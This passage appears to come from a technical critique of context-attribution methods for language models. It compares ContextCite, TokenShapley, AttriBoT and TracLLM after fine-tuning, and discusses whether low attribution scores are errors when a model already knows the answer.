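The methods don't predict a segment's source, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule that labels high-scoring segments "in-context" and the rest "in-weight". With three segments of each kind, random guessing scores 0.5.

### What changed after fine-tuning

They tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising pieces. It scores each piece by twice its leave-one-out effect or by its effect when added to an empty context, whichever is larger. In the two-copy example, TracLLM would therefore give each copy a score of 0.52.

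| Method | CAC, Llama 3 8B | CAC, Qwen3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-32B | BCS, Llama 3 8B | BCS, Qwen3-8B | BCS, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The BCS values are for the top three segments. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$, with $k$ from 1 to 3. This fits TracLLM's design, because it partly measures what a segment does alone, as Util does. For the top three segments, APS ranged from 0.20 for TokenShapley to 0.48 for ContextCite, both on Llama 3 8B.

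A CAC of 0.36 to 0.43 on Llama 3 8B is only a little above chance. Two random orders of six segments would average between 0.31 and 0.33, depending on how the calculation treats the end of the list. AttriBoT and TracLLM score 0.34 on Qwen3-8B, barely above that range.

The reason the rankings changed is less clear. One explanation is the knowledge the model gained from fine-tuning. The original and fine-tuned models may also give different answers to the same question, and those answers may depend on different passages. Or the fine-tuned model may depend so little on any of the six segments that tiny differences decide their order. Explaining the same answer for both models, and adding a control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, would separate these causes.

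Qwen3-32B's results show redundancy in a real context. The segment TracLLM ranked highest recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context on its own, but removing it lost only 25%. The other five segments evidently contained much of the same information.

The BCS results for Llama 3 8B may depend on very few questions. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, all 18 published values of Util and RmI are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This would happen if the full context produced a net gain of only eight correct answers, so that one question changed Util or RmI by 0.125. If so, the differences between methods on that model are too small to rank the methods reliably.

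SSP stayed close to 0.5 for every method and model, with a best result of 0.52. Trinh and colleagues correctly conclude that attribution scores can't separate the two sources, but I don't think this counts against the methods as measures of influence. SSP uses only questions that the fine-tuned model can already answer without context, so removing a passage of either kind should have little effect. According to the definition of SSP, the questions and answers also come from the training data. If the model had memorised the answers, it would need the passages even less.

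### Whether a near-zero score is an error

Trinh and colleagues want a method to give a high score to a segment that supports a correct answer, even if the model could answer correctly without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the opposite view in the ContextCite paper. They write that when a model's statement comes from its pre-training instead of the context, a method should not attribute the statement to any part of the context.

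The second view follows from defining attribution as influence. If a passage changed the answer before fine-tuning but no longer does, its score should fall. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley, which compares hidden states, changed only slightly. Someone checking whether a document supports an answer might prefer TokenShapley's consistency, but it is the wrong property for measuring what drives the answer.

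Trinh and colleagues are right that users can misread a low score, because it could mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could supply the same information without it. A system that discards low-scoring passages could therefore remove the text a reader needs to verify the answer.

DSA has the same ambiguity, because its labels stay the same when a model learns a fact. Suppose a model can answer a question about where photosynthesis happens without the science passage, and gives "leaves" a probability of 0.97 with both passages in the prompt. Deleting the science passage lowers this to 0.96, and deleting the story lowers it to 0.95, perhaps because the prompt looks less familiar. The log-probability falls by 0.010 and 0.021 respectively, so the story gets 67% of the mass. Even if the rest is all on labelled words, DSA is −0.34, which marks the scores as wrong although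 they match the effects of deletion.

### Answering SciQ from memory

The HETA dataset takes its questions from SciQ, which researchers often use without the passages. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu et al., 2026) uses SciQ to test what models know, with the answer options removed. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, shows the model only the question and four options by default. One of its examples asks what to call compounds that can accept electrons, such as O₂ or F₂. Guessing among four options gets 25%, so accuracy with options would overstate what a model can recall in the HETA prompt, which has none.

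Results on similar questions suggest that a strong model would often not need the passage. *Language Models as Science Tutors* (2024) tested models on questions about textbook chapters, with and without the chapter. These are the scores, in per cent, for questions whose answer was in the chapter:

| Model and type of question | With chapter | Without chapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question makes sense without the chapter | 93.9 | 89.8 |
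| GPT-4, question refers to the chapter | 89.6 | 63.0 |
| Llemma-34B-MathMix, question makes sense without the chapter | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| Llemma-34B-MathMix, question refers to the chapter | 60.0 | 40.1 |

SciQ questions are closer to the first kind, because they ask about general science and usually make sense by themselves. The chapter added only 4 to 5 points on questions of the first kind. But those results come from different questions and models, so we can't use them to estimate how often GPT-J or Llama-3.1-70B could answer a SciQ question without the sentence.

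Science questions can also depend heavily on the context. In *SciCUEval* (2025), GPT-4o scored 14.6% on questions about one set of scientific tables without the tables and 68.8% with them. But in *SciDQA* (2024), which asks about research papers, seven models scored about the same or worse when given the paper's text, possibly because they had seen the material in training or could give shallow answers without it. The need for a passage therefore has to be measured for each dataset and model.

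All ten methods in the HETA comparison scored highest on Llama-3.1-70B, presumably the model with the most stored knowledge. If stored knowledge were the main cause of the negative DSA values, that model should tend to have the lowest scores. The result is some evidence against that explanation, but the models differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

### Influence when the model knows the fact

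A passage can affect a model's output even when the model could answer correctly without it. Without the passage, a model might give the target token "leaves" a probability of 0.45 and "leaf" 0.40, and the passage's wording could raise "leaves" to 0.90. Accuracy would not reflect this change if the grader accepted both words.

Accuracy without the passage is therefore not enough to decide which items belong in the test. The direct check is to delete the science passage and measure $\Delta$, the fall in the target token's log-probability. $\Delta$ is 0.69 in the original running example and 0.01 for the model that had already learned the answer, so the filter suggested earlier for the HETA dataset would keep the first case and drop the second.

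Researchers already make such comparisons. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) gives models the original context, no context, a random irrelevant context, or the original plus a random one. These match the four combinations of passages in the running example. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares nanochat models' answers with and without a passage. The pre-training data for these models is public, so researchers can look up whether a model saw the answer in training, without teaching it new facts.

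With $\Delta$ for every item, one could test whether stored knowledge explains the negative DSA values. If it does, DSA should rise clearly on the items where the passage matters. If DSA for ContextCite and Integrated Gradients stays below zero on those items, the cause must be something else, such as the length of the story or the conversion of scores to mass. The discarded items are useful too, because a faithful method should usually give the passage a larger effect when $\Delta$ is larger. Checking this requires the scores before scaling.

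Deletion can still miss a passage that the model used. If the model took "leaves" from the passage but could also have recalled it from training, $\Delta$ would be close to zero, as it is when only one of two copies is deleted. Changing "leaves" to "roots" in the passage would help detect this. If the probability of "leaves" then fell from 0.97 to 0.40, the model must have been sensitive to what the passage said. But the size of that fall would overstate the original passage's influence, as with any replacement that suggests a wrong answer.
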